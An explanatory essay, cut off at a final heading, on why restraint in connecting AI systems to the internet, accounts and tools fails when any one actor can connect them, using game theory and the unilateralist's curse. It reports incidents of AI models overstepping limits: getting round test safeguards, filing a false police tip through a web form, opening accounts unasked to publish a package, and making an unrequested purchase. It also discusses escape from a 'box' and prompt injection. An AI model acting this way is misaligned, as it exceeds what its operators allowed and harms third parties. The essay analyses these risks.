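# Holding back AI connections when any one actor can make them

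## What it means to hold back an AI system's connections

An AI system's connectivity is the set of channels through which it can read from or act on the world outside its own computer. A chatbot that only answers in text has almost none. An AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with tools, may run on the same model as the chatbot but have a web browser, a company's email account and a way to pay for things. Restraint means choosing not to give a system a channel that one could give it.

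Developers may hold back a connection because the system could make mistakes, criminals could misuse it, or it could do things its operators never asked for. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the AI company Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal tests in October 2026, after finding cases in which its Claude models had got around limits and misused real websites. Such a decision binds only the company that makes it. Another developer, or a customer with the right software, can give a comparable system the same connection, so people who propose restraint are soon told that someone else will connect it anyway.

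Well before today's chatbots, researchers proposed limiting an advanced AI's connections by running it in a "box", an isolated computer with tightly restricted inputs and outputs, and using it only to answer questions. Many of them saw isolation as a supplement to giving the system safe goals, because a capable enough system might exploit a software flaw or persuade someone to let it out.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) later put the old advice into a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI. He advised against teaching such a system to code, connecting it to the internet, giving it a public API (an interface through which other people's software can use the model) or starting an arms race. He judged that the industry had broken every rule. The list is a summary made in hindsight, so it shows how people remembered the proposal but is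 not evidence that developers had ever agreed to it.

### The ladder of connectivity

Channels differ widely in what they let a system do. In August 2025, after a workshop with about 140 experts, the US standards agency NIST published *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which sorts agents' tools by whether they can only read or can also change things, and by whether they work in a trusted setting or among untrusted material such as the open internet. The channels can be ranked roughly by what can go wrong.

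The least connected AI system only produces text. If a user asks for an email to a landlord, the system drafts it, and nothing happens until the user copies the draft and sends it.

At the next level up, the system reads the web, as research assistants do when they search for sources and write a report. Reading changes nothing on the sites, but it exposes the system to whatever people have written there, including instructions planted to hijack it. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent can carry out a planted instruction only if it also has tools to act.

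Submitting forms is the next step, and technically a small one, since the system can already see the page with the button. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police department's systems flagged it as spam, and Anthropic learned of the tip more than two months later.

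Running code with network access is a step above filling in forms. A program in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it from reaching anything outside, can damage only what is inside. With a network connection, the same program can download software, send data away or probe other people's machines, faster than anyone could by clicking through web pages.

Accounts and credentials let the system act in somebody's name, for example by sending mail as an employee or spending a customer's money. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recounts a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as purchases.

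The top level is equipment, such as laboratory instruments, factory robots and drones. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes how agents' actions have widened from a fixed menu of software commands to free-form code, screen control and the direct movement of robots, with Google's Gemini Robotics as an example of the last. Equipment also includes weapons. An agent can steer an armed drone through the same kind of channel as a camera drone, but a wrong command to the armed one may kill someone.

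The order is only rough. A robotic arm in a locked laboratory may be less dangerous than an email account, and a system on one rung can sometimes reach the next by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a model with an unintended internet connection set out to publish a software package. It needed an account with the package registry, which required an email address. Nobody had given it either account, so it found a free email provider, opened both accounts and published the package.

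Use of agent tools has been shifting toward tools that act. Stein sorted 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that read, those that reason and those that act, and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that act rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Downloads do not show what agents did with the tools, and they overrepresent software developers, so the figures are better evidence of the trend than of the exact shares.

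### Who can add a rung

A model's developer can extend its reach, and so can customers, who do so whenever they switch on a tool or hand over a password. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a Drive tool, gives the login to an agent with a browser, or gives an access key to an agent that runs code.

Makers of add-on tools can connect an AI system to a service before its developer does. Most large developers now support the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for plugging tools into AI models, and anyone can publish a tool that follows it. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on December 5, 2024. Anthropic built a calendar connection into its own product in April 2025, and OpenAI did so in August. Writing these tools has also become easier. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of new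 tool packages in January 2025 and in 62 percent in February 2026.

A testing contractor can add a channel by accident, as in the incidents that Anthropic investigated, where a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor left the contractor's test environment connected to the live internet. Governments can also add channels deliberately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

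If only developers promised to hold back connections, an AI system could therefore still be connected in several other ways. However, the reasoning about what others will do is easiest to follow with only two parties.

### Three problems behind one sentence

"Someone else will connect it anyway" can describe three different situations. Suppose two developers, A and B, have comparable systems, and each must either isolate its system or connect it without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for A and then for B in two games.

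| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both isolate | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A connects, B isolates | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A isolates, B connects | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both connect | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

#### The prisoner's dilemma

If B isolates, A gets 3 by isolating and 4 by connecting, perhaps because customers move to the product that can do more. If B connects, A gets 1 by isolating and 2 by connecting. A gains a point by connecting in either case, and so does B, so both connect and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had isolated.

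A would connect even if it were certain that B would not, so its forecast about "someone else" does not affect its choice here. A mutual promise does not help either, because each developer would gain by breaking it. A penalty does help. If whoever connects pays a fine of 1.5, a lone connector gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get if both stayed isolated. If both connect, each gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 it would get by staying isolated while the other connects. Any fine above 1 has this effect, provided it applies to both developers. If it applies only to A, then A isolates, B connects, and A gets 1. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists regulation and legal liability among the ways to change payoffs like this.

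Many writers model AI competition in general as a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, extends the game to many players and offers the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as confirmation, since both sides went from dozens to thousands of drones a month within two years despite international talks on limiting such weapons. But a build-up on both sides is weak evidence for a prisoner's dilemma, because two parties who would each have held back if they had trusted the other can also end up building more weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on the race to build AI of general human ability, accepts that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma but argues that they have the payoffs wrong, because racing raises risks for the racer too and makes rivals more likely to race.

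#### The assurance game

Suppose A and B both fear what a connected system might do, including their own. Mutual isolation is now worth 4 to each, and connecting alone is worth only 3. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. A does best to isolate if B isolates, but still does best to connect if B connects, since connecting is then worth 2 to A and isolating only 1.

Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will isolate. The expected payoffs for A are:

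Isolating: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Connecting: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Isolating is better when 1 + 3p > 2 + p, which simplifies to p > ½. At 60 percent confidence in B, isolating is worth 2.8 and connecting 2.6. At 40 percent, isolating is worth 2.2 and connecting 2.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, isolating is worth 1 + 2p and connecting 2 + 2p, so connecting is worth 1 more whatever the value of p.

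The one-half threshold depends on the payoffs chosen here. If isolating alone were worth 0 instead of 1, because the isolated developer would go out of business, A would need to be more than two-thirds confident in B. Askell and colleagues state the comparison for any payoffs. It follows that one can help either by making A more confident in B or by reducing A's loss from misplaced trust, which lowers the confidence A needs.

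In this game, the belief that "someone else will connect it anyway" can make itself true, because A connects if it expects B to, and B connects if it expects A to. The remedy is assurance. Each needs evidence that the other is in fact isolating, such as access for inspectors or records that outsiders can check. A penalty would also work, but it may be more than the problem needs. Askell and colleagues note that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game, but not the reverse.

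The danger two developers see largely determines which game they are in. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. In a middle range, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, much as in the assurance game. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. The model covers the speed of development, not connections, but a secret connection would pose a similar difficulty.

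When the danger is low, there may be no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two players each earn 2 points per round if both act unsafely and 1 if both act safely. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Only the chance of losing everything at the end turns it into a dilemma. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each over the game, and two who were always unsafe could expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Mutual safety is better once the chance of loss exceeds 9 in 68, or about 13 percent. Developers who think the danger of connecting is below such a threshold will see no problem for a penalty or an inspection to fix.

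#### Honest disagreement

Suppose now that A and B each want what is best for everyone, not just for themselves, and are deciding whether to give their systems access to hospital records. After equally careful study, A estimates the net benefit to the public at +2 and B estimates it at −3. If either can connect alone, A goes ahead, and B's estimate has no effect on the outcome. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one overestimates the benefit, which causes what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

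The remedies for the two games don't work well here. A large enough fine would stop A whether or not A was right. Assurance that B will isolate wouldn't stop A, and might make connecting seem more urgent, since otherwise no patient would benefit. A and B lack a shared decision. They could exchange their evidence and see whether their estimates change, or agree beforehand on a rule or a body that decides for both. If the rule were to average their estimates, the result would be −0.5 and the records would stay closed, unless A knew something that changed B's mind.

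This case is easy to overlook because people who model competition usually assume that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues make the same assumption, as a worst case, but warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

Real disputes mix these problems, and the usual slogans do not separate them. Tegmark's "No player can pause alone" could describe a prisoner's dilemma or a failure of trust. One way to tell the problems apart is to ask what a developer would do if it knew for certain that nobody else would connect. In the assurance game, it would isolate its system. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would connect and hope that the others never did. A developer that sincerely thought the connection beneficial would also connect, but would be glad to see the others follow. The answers need checking against conduct, because a developer that wants the advantage has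 a strong reason to present its choice as an honest difference of opinion.

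## The case that one connection undoes everyone's restraint

Pessimists expect restraint to fail for two reasons. The first is that developers will not hold back, because they gain from connecting an AI system. The second is that even if every developer wanted only what was best for everyone, one of them would sooner or later misjudge and connect a system.

### Why developers might not hold back

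Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the first reason in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, and they answer the title's question with "They won't." The page is part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares recall that fifteen years earlier, sceptics told them nobody would be foolish enough to let an advanced AI out of its box. They replied that isolating an AI is easy but defeats the purpose of building it. Burying the computers under a dozen metres of concrete would make the AI harmless, but an AI that has no effect on the world can't cure cancer.

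A useful AI has to affect the world somehow, and they think any such effect gives it a channel. Suppose a developer lets the AI talk to only one person, Alice, whose job is to build the technology it describes. If the AI is far more intelligent than she is, Alice will take many steps she does not understand, and the AI will in effect act through her. It would not need to persuade her to release it, although they think a capable enough AI could. Yudkowsky once bet someone that, while playing an AI in a private chat, he could persuade them to let him out, and he won. A private game between two people is weak evidence about AI systems, but the argument about Alice does not depend on it.

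That argument is strongest for an AI whose output nobody can check. A tenant can read a drafted email before sending it to the landlord, so a system on the lowest rung of the ladder of connectivity can be useful and still fairly safe. A design for an unfamiliar machine is harder to check, and people may be unable to check a superintelligence's design. Developers who isolate a system therefore lose little of its usefulness in some cases and nearly all of it in others.

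Developers also connect their systems because customers pay for it. An assistant that can read email and search the web is worth more than one that can't, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Microsoft and Apple were already selling devices and software with AI that has access to a user's email, photos and calendar. They add that smaller firms tend to connect each new model to every tool they can. For some developers, connection is part of the goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei defines "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and equipped with every interface a remote worker would have, including internet access. Amodei runs Anthropic, which many people consider one of the more cautious developers.

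Developers have sometimes held back for a while when they saw a specific problem, so "they won't" is too strong. Anthropic restricted internet access in its own tests. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed development over safety concerns, then resumed it once they had added safeguards. These cases are poor evidence that a developer would permanently give up a connection that its customers pay for.

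#### What happens to a developer that abstains

If one company kept its AI so constrained that it had no freedom to act, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that control of the future would go to a different AI, built by "a more reckless actor". In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, they similarly argue that if OpenAI shut down, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or some other company or nation would take its place. They also doubt that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could shut it down, because the company and its partner Microsoft would resist and might replace him.

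Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that we can't count on reckless companies to be incompetent and fall behind, because cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants in their industries. Two examples chosen because the companies survived can't show that recklessness usually helps a company compete, but they do show that a company can be both reckless and competent.

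Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the race to superintelligence everywhere, through a plan that works even if the heads of AI companies object. They see the weakness of one company's restraint as a reason to take the decision away from companies, rather than a reason for a careful developer to connect its system.

### The unilateralist's curse

The second reason for pessimism applies even if nobody is greedy or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Each nation assesses the idea separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the particles, which lowers the temperature for everybody.

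Like the two developers deciding about hospital records, these nations are in a unilateralist situation, where any one of them can bring about an outcome that affects them all, whatever the others decide. According to Bostrom and colleagues, well-meaning actors who each follow their own judgement in such a situation will act too often, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

The argument uses a short model in which N actors each decide whether to take the same action, such as giving AI systems a certain kind of access. V* is the action's true value to the world as a whole, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error, and each actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. Overestimates are as common as underestimates, and the errors are independent, so knowing one actor's error doesn't help predict another's.

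Suppose V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it. An actor wrongly goes ahead only if its error is above +1, which lifts its estimate above zero. The chance of that is 15.9 percent, so one actor has an 84.1 percent chance of rightly holding back.

With five actors, all five have to hold back. The chance of that is 0.841 multiplied by itself five times, or 42.2 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 57.8 percent. In general:

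Chance that someone wrongly acts = 1 − F(−V*)^N

F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, so F(−V*) is the chance that one actor holds back when V* is negative. Raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N actors hold back. The table shows how this chance varies with the harm a connection does.

| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
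| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

With V* at −1, a single actor would probably make the right decision, but a group of twenty equally competent actors would almost certainly make the wrong one. The curse is weaker for very harmful connections, since few people would misjudge them badly enough to think them worth making.

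Unilateral action rarely causes the opposite mistake, which is forgoing a beneficial connection. If the connection were actually worth +1, the world would miss the benefit only if all five actors underestimated its value enough to hold back, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

#### Why good intentions do not help

Every actor in the model wants what is best for everyone, and each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. But the group's decision depends entirely on its most optimistic member. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with a classic result about juries, in which the average judgement of a reasonably competent group becomes more reliable as the group grows, whereas the highest estimate becomes less reliable. On average, the most optimistic of five actors overestimates the value by 1.16, and the most optimistic of twenty by 1.87.

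A developer can reduce the danger by studying the connection more thoroughly, but not by being more sincere about the public good. If careful study halved the size of everybody's errors, an actor would have to be wrong by two standard deviations to connect at V* = −1, and the chance that at least one of five did so would fall from 57.8 to 10.9 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues also give historical examples. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people in Australia could have released rabbits into the wild. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought in a dozen or two from England, thinking that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because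 they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to judge that decision. These cases show that the curse can happen but not how often, because historians seldom record the occasions when many people could have done something harmful and nobody did.

#### The same mistake in auctions

The unilateralist's curse takes its name from the winner's curse, a problem that oil engineers noticed in the early 1970s. Companies that won auctions for US oil leases were earning surprisingly little from them. UNSW's *Dissecting the Nobel* (2020) explains that the highest bid reflected the most optimistic estimate of the oil in the ground, while the true amount was probably closer to the average estimate.

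Suppose a lease is worth $100 million and five companies value it at $70 million, $85 million, $100 million, $115 million and $130 million. Their estimates are right on average, but if each company bids what it thinks the lease is worth, the fifth company wins and overpays by $30 million. An excerpt in Fortune (2025) from a book on the winner's curse by the economists Richard Thaler and Alex Imas explains why companies were slow to see this. A company won the auctions where its geologists had been especially optimistic, so its wins were not a random sample of its bids. Imas told Knowledge at Wharton that as more bidders enter an auction, an extreme optimist becomes more likely to win it.

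Now suppose five developers estimate the public value of a connection at −2.2, −1.6, −1, −0.4 and +0.2. The average, −1, is again exactly right, but the fifth developer connects because its own estimate is positive. An oil company that bids too much loses its own money, so it has a reason to bid less next time. The fifth developer's mistake harms everyone, including the four that correctly judged the connection harmful, and it may notice little of the damage.

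### How well the model fits AI connections

The worked figures depend on assumptions that Bostrom and colleagues chose for simplicity. Some make the curse look milder than it would be among AI developers, and others make it look worse. The model also assumes that actors follow their own estimates without allowing for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that fully rational actors would allow for it.

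#### How many actors there are

The number of actors, N, is hard to determine. If a connection is dangerous only with the most capable systems, the actors may be a handful of companies. But customers, toolmakers, contractors and governments can add connections too, and N grows quickly once people outside those companies can run a comparable system.

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, anyone with suitable hardware can download it and connect it to whatever they like. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls such releases irreversible and finds that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed considerably. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model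 on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. That test doesn't measure how well a model would act with a live connection, so the result can't establish how many people could do a particular kind of harm.

Having many actors matters most for connections that nearly everyone would reject. At V* = −2, it takes 31 actors to make a wrong decision more likely than not, and at V* = −3 it takes 514. A few companies would probably never make so large an error, but a popular open-weight model can have far more than 514 users.

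These last figures rely on the extreme end of the bell curve, where the model is least trustworthy. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that the chance of a wrong decision approaches certainty as N grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be. If nobody could overestimate the value by more than 2.5, nobody would make a connection with V* = −3, however many actors there were. There may well be connections so obviously dangerous that no well-meaning person would make them. Malicious people might still make them, but the model leaves such people out.

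In the model, each actor also decides only once, although developers face the choice again with every new AI model and tool. If five developers each made four decisions with independent errors, the chance of at least one mistake at V* = −1 would be 97 percent, the same as for twenty actors deciding once. But a developer would probably repeat much of its earlier reasoning each time, so the true figure should be lower.

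#### Private gain

Real developers also care about revenue. Suppose each developer gains a private benefit of 0.5 from connecting, and so goes ahead whenever it estimates the public value to be above −0.5. At V* = −1, the public still loses 1 if anyone connects, but an error above +0.5 is now enough for a developer to go ahead. The chance that a single developer does so rises from 15.9 to 30.9 percent, and the chance that at least one of five does rises from 57.8 to 84 percent.

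Auction theory makes a similar distinction. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* (2022), separates an object's common value, which is the same for all bidders, from its private value to one of them. A house's future market price is part of its common value, while being close to one bidder's workplace gives it private value to that bidder. That bidder can sensibly offer more, because they pay for the house themselves. A developer with a large private gain from connecting will also connect on a worse estimate of the common value, but other people bear much of the loss.

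It may seem that a big enough disaster would outweigh any private gain, since the developer would suffer too. The finance researcher Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race it may not. Tan models two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and whoever deployed it wins a prize V. Otherwise both rivals suffer a loss D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

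Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

With π = 0.8, V = 20, I = 8 and D = 100, deploying first is worth 16 − 20 − 8 = −12, and letting the rival deploy is worth −20. A developer would therefore rather deploy, even though it expects a loss. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −192 and −200, and deploying would still be better by 8, because the expected harm from the disaster is the same whoever deploys. Tan calls the range of cases in which rivals deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and shows that it widens as the disaster gets worse.

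The size of the disaster is irrelevant in the model only because the model assumes the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. If the rival would also wait, waiting would be worth 0, which is better than −12, and a larger disaster would be a stronger reason to wait. Tan defends the assumption by saying the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. The model therefore shows what follows if "someone else will connect it anyway", but it isn't evidence that someone else will.

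Individual employees may reason in a similar way. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an engineer with a six- or seven-figure salary who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone but that resigning would barely change the odds. They think this explanation is partly true but overused, and that ordinary wishful thinking explains more.

#### Who becomes a developer

In the model, overestimates and underestimates are equally common, but the people able to connect an advanced AI system are not a random sample. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who understood the danger of superintelligence didn't start AI companies, and that the people who started them had somehow convinced themselves that things would be fine. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that a vote among those able to do something would lean towards going ahead, because some of those who can't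 do it once judged it a bad idea and stopped working towards it.

If this selection made every developer overestimate the value of connecting by 0.5, it would have the same effect as the private bonus, and the chance that at least one of five developers connects would again be 84 percent. If developers were instead too cautious by 0.5, that chance would fall to 29 percent. Caution protects less as the number of developers grows, however, and with twenty equally cautious developers the chance would be 75 percent.

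The evidence for selection is mixed. Shortly before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Both had plainly heard the case for danger. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some founders of AI companies never quite believed it, but this is a guess by two of the founders' fiercest critics. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, whatever the founders believe, most people who found the danger a decisive reason to stay out did stay out, and now have no system to hold back.

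#### Shared errors

Developers are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, because they read the same research, use many of the same tests, and hire from one another. If a widely used safety test misses a problem, several companies may miss it.

The curse is milder when developers' errors are correlated. If five developers always make the same error, the chance that any of them wrongly connects at V* = −1 is 15.9 percent, the same as for one developer, compared with 57.8 percent when their errors are independent. If the correlation between any two developers' errors is 0.5, the chance is about 41 percent, roughly the same as for three independent developers.

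When developers do share an error, though, they all connect at once. On average, about 0.8 of the five developers wrongly connect, whether or not their errors are shared. Independent errors often lead one developer to connect wrongly, while identical errors usually lead none to and occasionally lead all five to. So shared errors help only if the harm is threshold harm, meaning that the first connection causes all the damage, which is an assumption of the model. If each further connection added as much damage as the one before, the average damage would be the same in both cases.

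#### Checks after the decision

In the model, an action takes effect as soon as one actor chooses it, but many real decisions still need other people's approval. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but asks where it matters in practice. In his example, a researcher's computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Many competing researchers could propose such a molecule, and the most optimistic one probably will. Armstrong thinks this researcher should, because a drug must pass many later stages of testing, some of which exist only to find side effects and dangers.

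Armstrong expected the curse to matter most where society lacks such protections, and named three kinds of case: small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. He thought future AI would fit all three, though he explicitly excluded the AI of 2016. Some checks do apply after an AI system is connected today. For example, a spam filter caught Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. But a spam filter is a much weaker check than a drug trial, and a person who connects an AI system usually needs no one's approval before it starts to act.

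#### When it matters who connects

Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the value of an action does not depend on who takes it. This is reasonable for publishing a bomb design, since the information is the same whoever publishes it. But AI systems differ in ability, and developers differ in how well they can monitor and stop their systems, so the same connection may be safe with one system and dangerous with another.

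The formula can then give a misleading answer. Suppose three of five developers have good safeguards, and connecting any of their systems would be worth +0.5 to the public. The other two have poor safeguards, and connecting either of their systems would be worth −2. The chance that at least one developer connects is about 97 percent, but mostly because the careful developers correctly go ahead. The chance that at least one of the careless developers wrongly connects is only 4.5 percent. If the careless developers also failed to notice their own carelessness, and each overestimated the value of connecting its system by 1.5 on top of the usual random error, that chance would rise to 52 percent.

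Differences between developers also give each of them a new reason to go first. In Tan's model, suppose a developer believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Letting the rival deploy is worth −30 to the developer and deploying first is worth −12, so the advantage of going first rises from 8 to 18. Tan calls the extra 10 the "saviour premium", which is the size of the disaster multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the premium would be 100. A developer that believes it is safer than its rival therefore has more reason to hurry the worse it expects a disaster to be.

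Tan describes the saviour premium as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but they have different causes. The curse comes from disagreement about one shared value and would arise even among actors who trusted one another completely, whereas the saviour premium comes from distrust. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, each of whom has presented his company as a safer alternative to somebody else. Such statements are also good publicity, so we can't tell from them how much the belief affects what the companies do.

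Bostrom and colleagues describe an older case in which fear of a rival changed someone's judgement. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, but at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and that sharing the idea was now in the public interest. He confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

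## The case for connecting because a rival will

Rotblat shared his idea because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb already. People who want to connect an AI system often give the same kind of reason. Set out in steps, it is:

1. If we don't connect a system like this, someone else will.
2. The result will be no better if they do it first, and it may be worse.
3. So connecting it ourselves does no added harm, and may do some good.

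This is the replaceability argument. Whoever refuses to do something harmful only makes room for a replacement.

The modest version of the argument is an excuse, since it shows at most that connecting makes things no worse. The stronger version gives a careful developer a positive reason to connect, and even to connect first. The developer can give a new capability to a few people, find out what goes wrong and fix it before millions rely on it. It can also set a standard for other companies and build defences they can copy. If it abstains, it learns less and loses customers and influence to less careful companies.

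### Who makes the argument

Anthropic came close to making the whole argument in August 2025, when it began letting its Claude model operate people's web browsers. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, it called AI that uses a browser "inevitable" because so much work happens in browsers. It added that feedback from trusted partners would help it build better safeguards, so that safety would keep pace with capability. The pilot was open to 1,000 subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Perplexity, Google and Microsoft were already developing their own browser AI.

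The company later applied similar reasoning to AI development as a whole. In February Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework it uses to limit catastrophic risks. The old version had committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In the new text, Anthropic blamed "a collective action problem" for the change. It wrote that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

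American officials tend to talk about winning a race. Examples in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) include the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation of a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These officials fear a rival's victory even if the rival's system works perfectly, so careful safeguards matter less in their version of the argument than in Anthropic's.

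### Will someone else do it?

If Anthropic had not offered a browser agent in 2025, people could still have let another company's AI use their browsers.

Other forecasts of this kind are shakier. In its scaling policy, Anthropic feared that a careful developer would pause while careless ones raced on. It conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears.

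The prediction that "someone will do it" is also safer when "it" is vague. In August 2025, it was nearly certain that some company would let an AI use a browser. It was less certain that some company would soon let one act across a user's accounts without asking permission for each step. A developer about to allow that can't rely on the evidence that someone will let an AI use a browser. Anthropic's own product changed in this way. About a year after the pilot, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that every paying customer could use it and that Claude no longer needed approval for every action. Instead, a program called a safety classifier now screens each action before Claude takes it.

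### Does it matter who goes first?

Anthropic says it used the pilot to strengthen its defences against prompt injection, the planting of instructions to hijack an agent. Gradual release is meant to work this way. But after the general release, Anthropic still named prompt injection as the chief risk in *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, doubted that anyone could solve the problem. Two days before the pilot began, he had written that he strongly expected the whole idea of a browser agent to be "fatally flawed". But he credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the dangers.

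If nobody can make such a product fully safe, a careful company does good mainly by drawing users away from worse products. Suppose 100,000 people use a careless company's browser agent, and attackers hijack the agents of one user in 1,000 each year, or 100 people. A careful company then launches an agent that is half as easy to hijack and attracts 50,000 users, of whom 25 become victims. If 40,000 of them switched from the careless product, the total falls to 85. If only 10,000 switched and the other 40,000 would otherwise have used no agent, the total rises to 115. In this example, the careful company reduces harm only if more than half its users come from the careless one, and a trusted name may well attract people who would otherwise have stayed away.

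The benefit of learning justifies only as much access as the learning requires. A pilot with 1,000 users can reveal common attacks, though rare ones may appear only at a larger scale. But a company releases a product to every paying customer mostly for reasons other than learning.

### If a rival really is certain to do it

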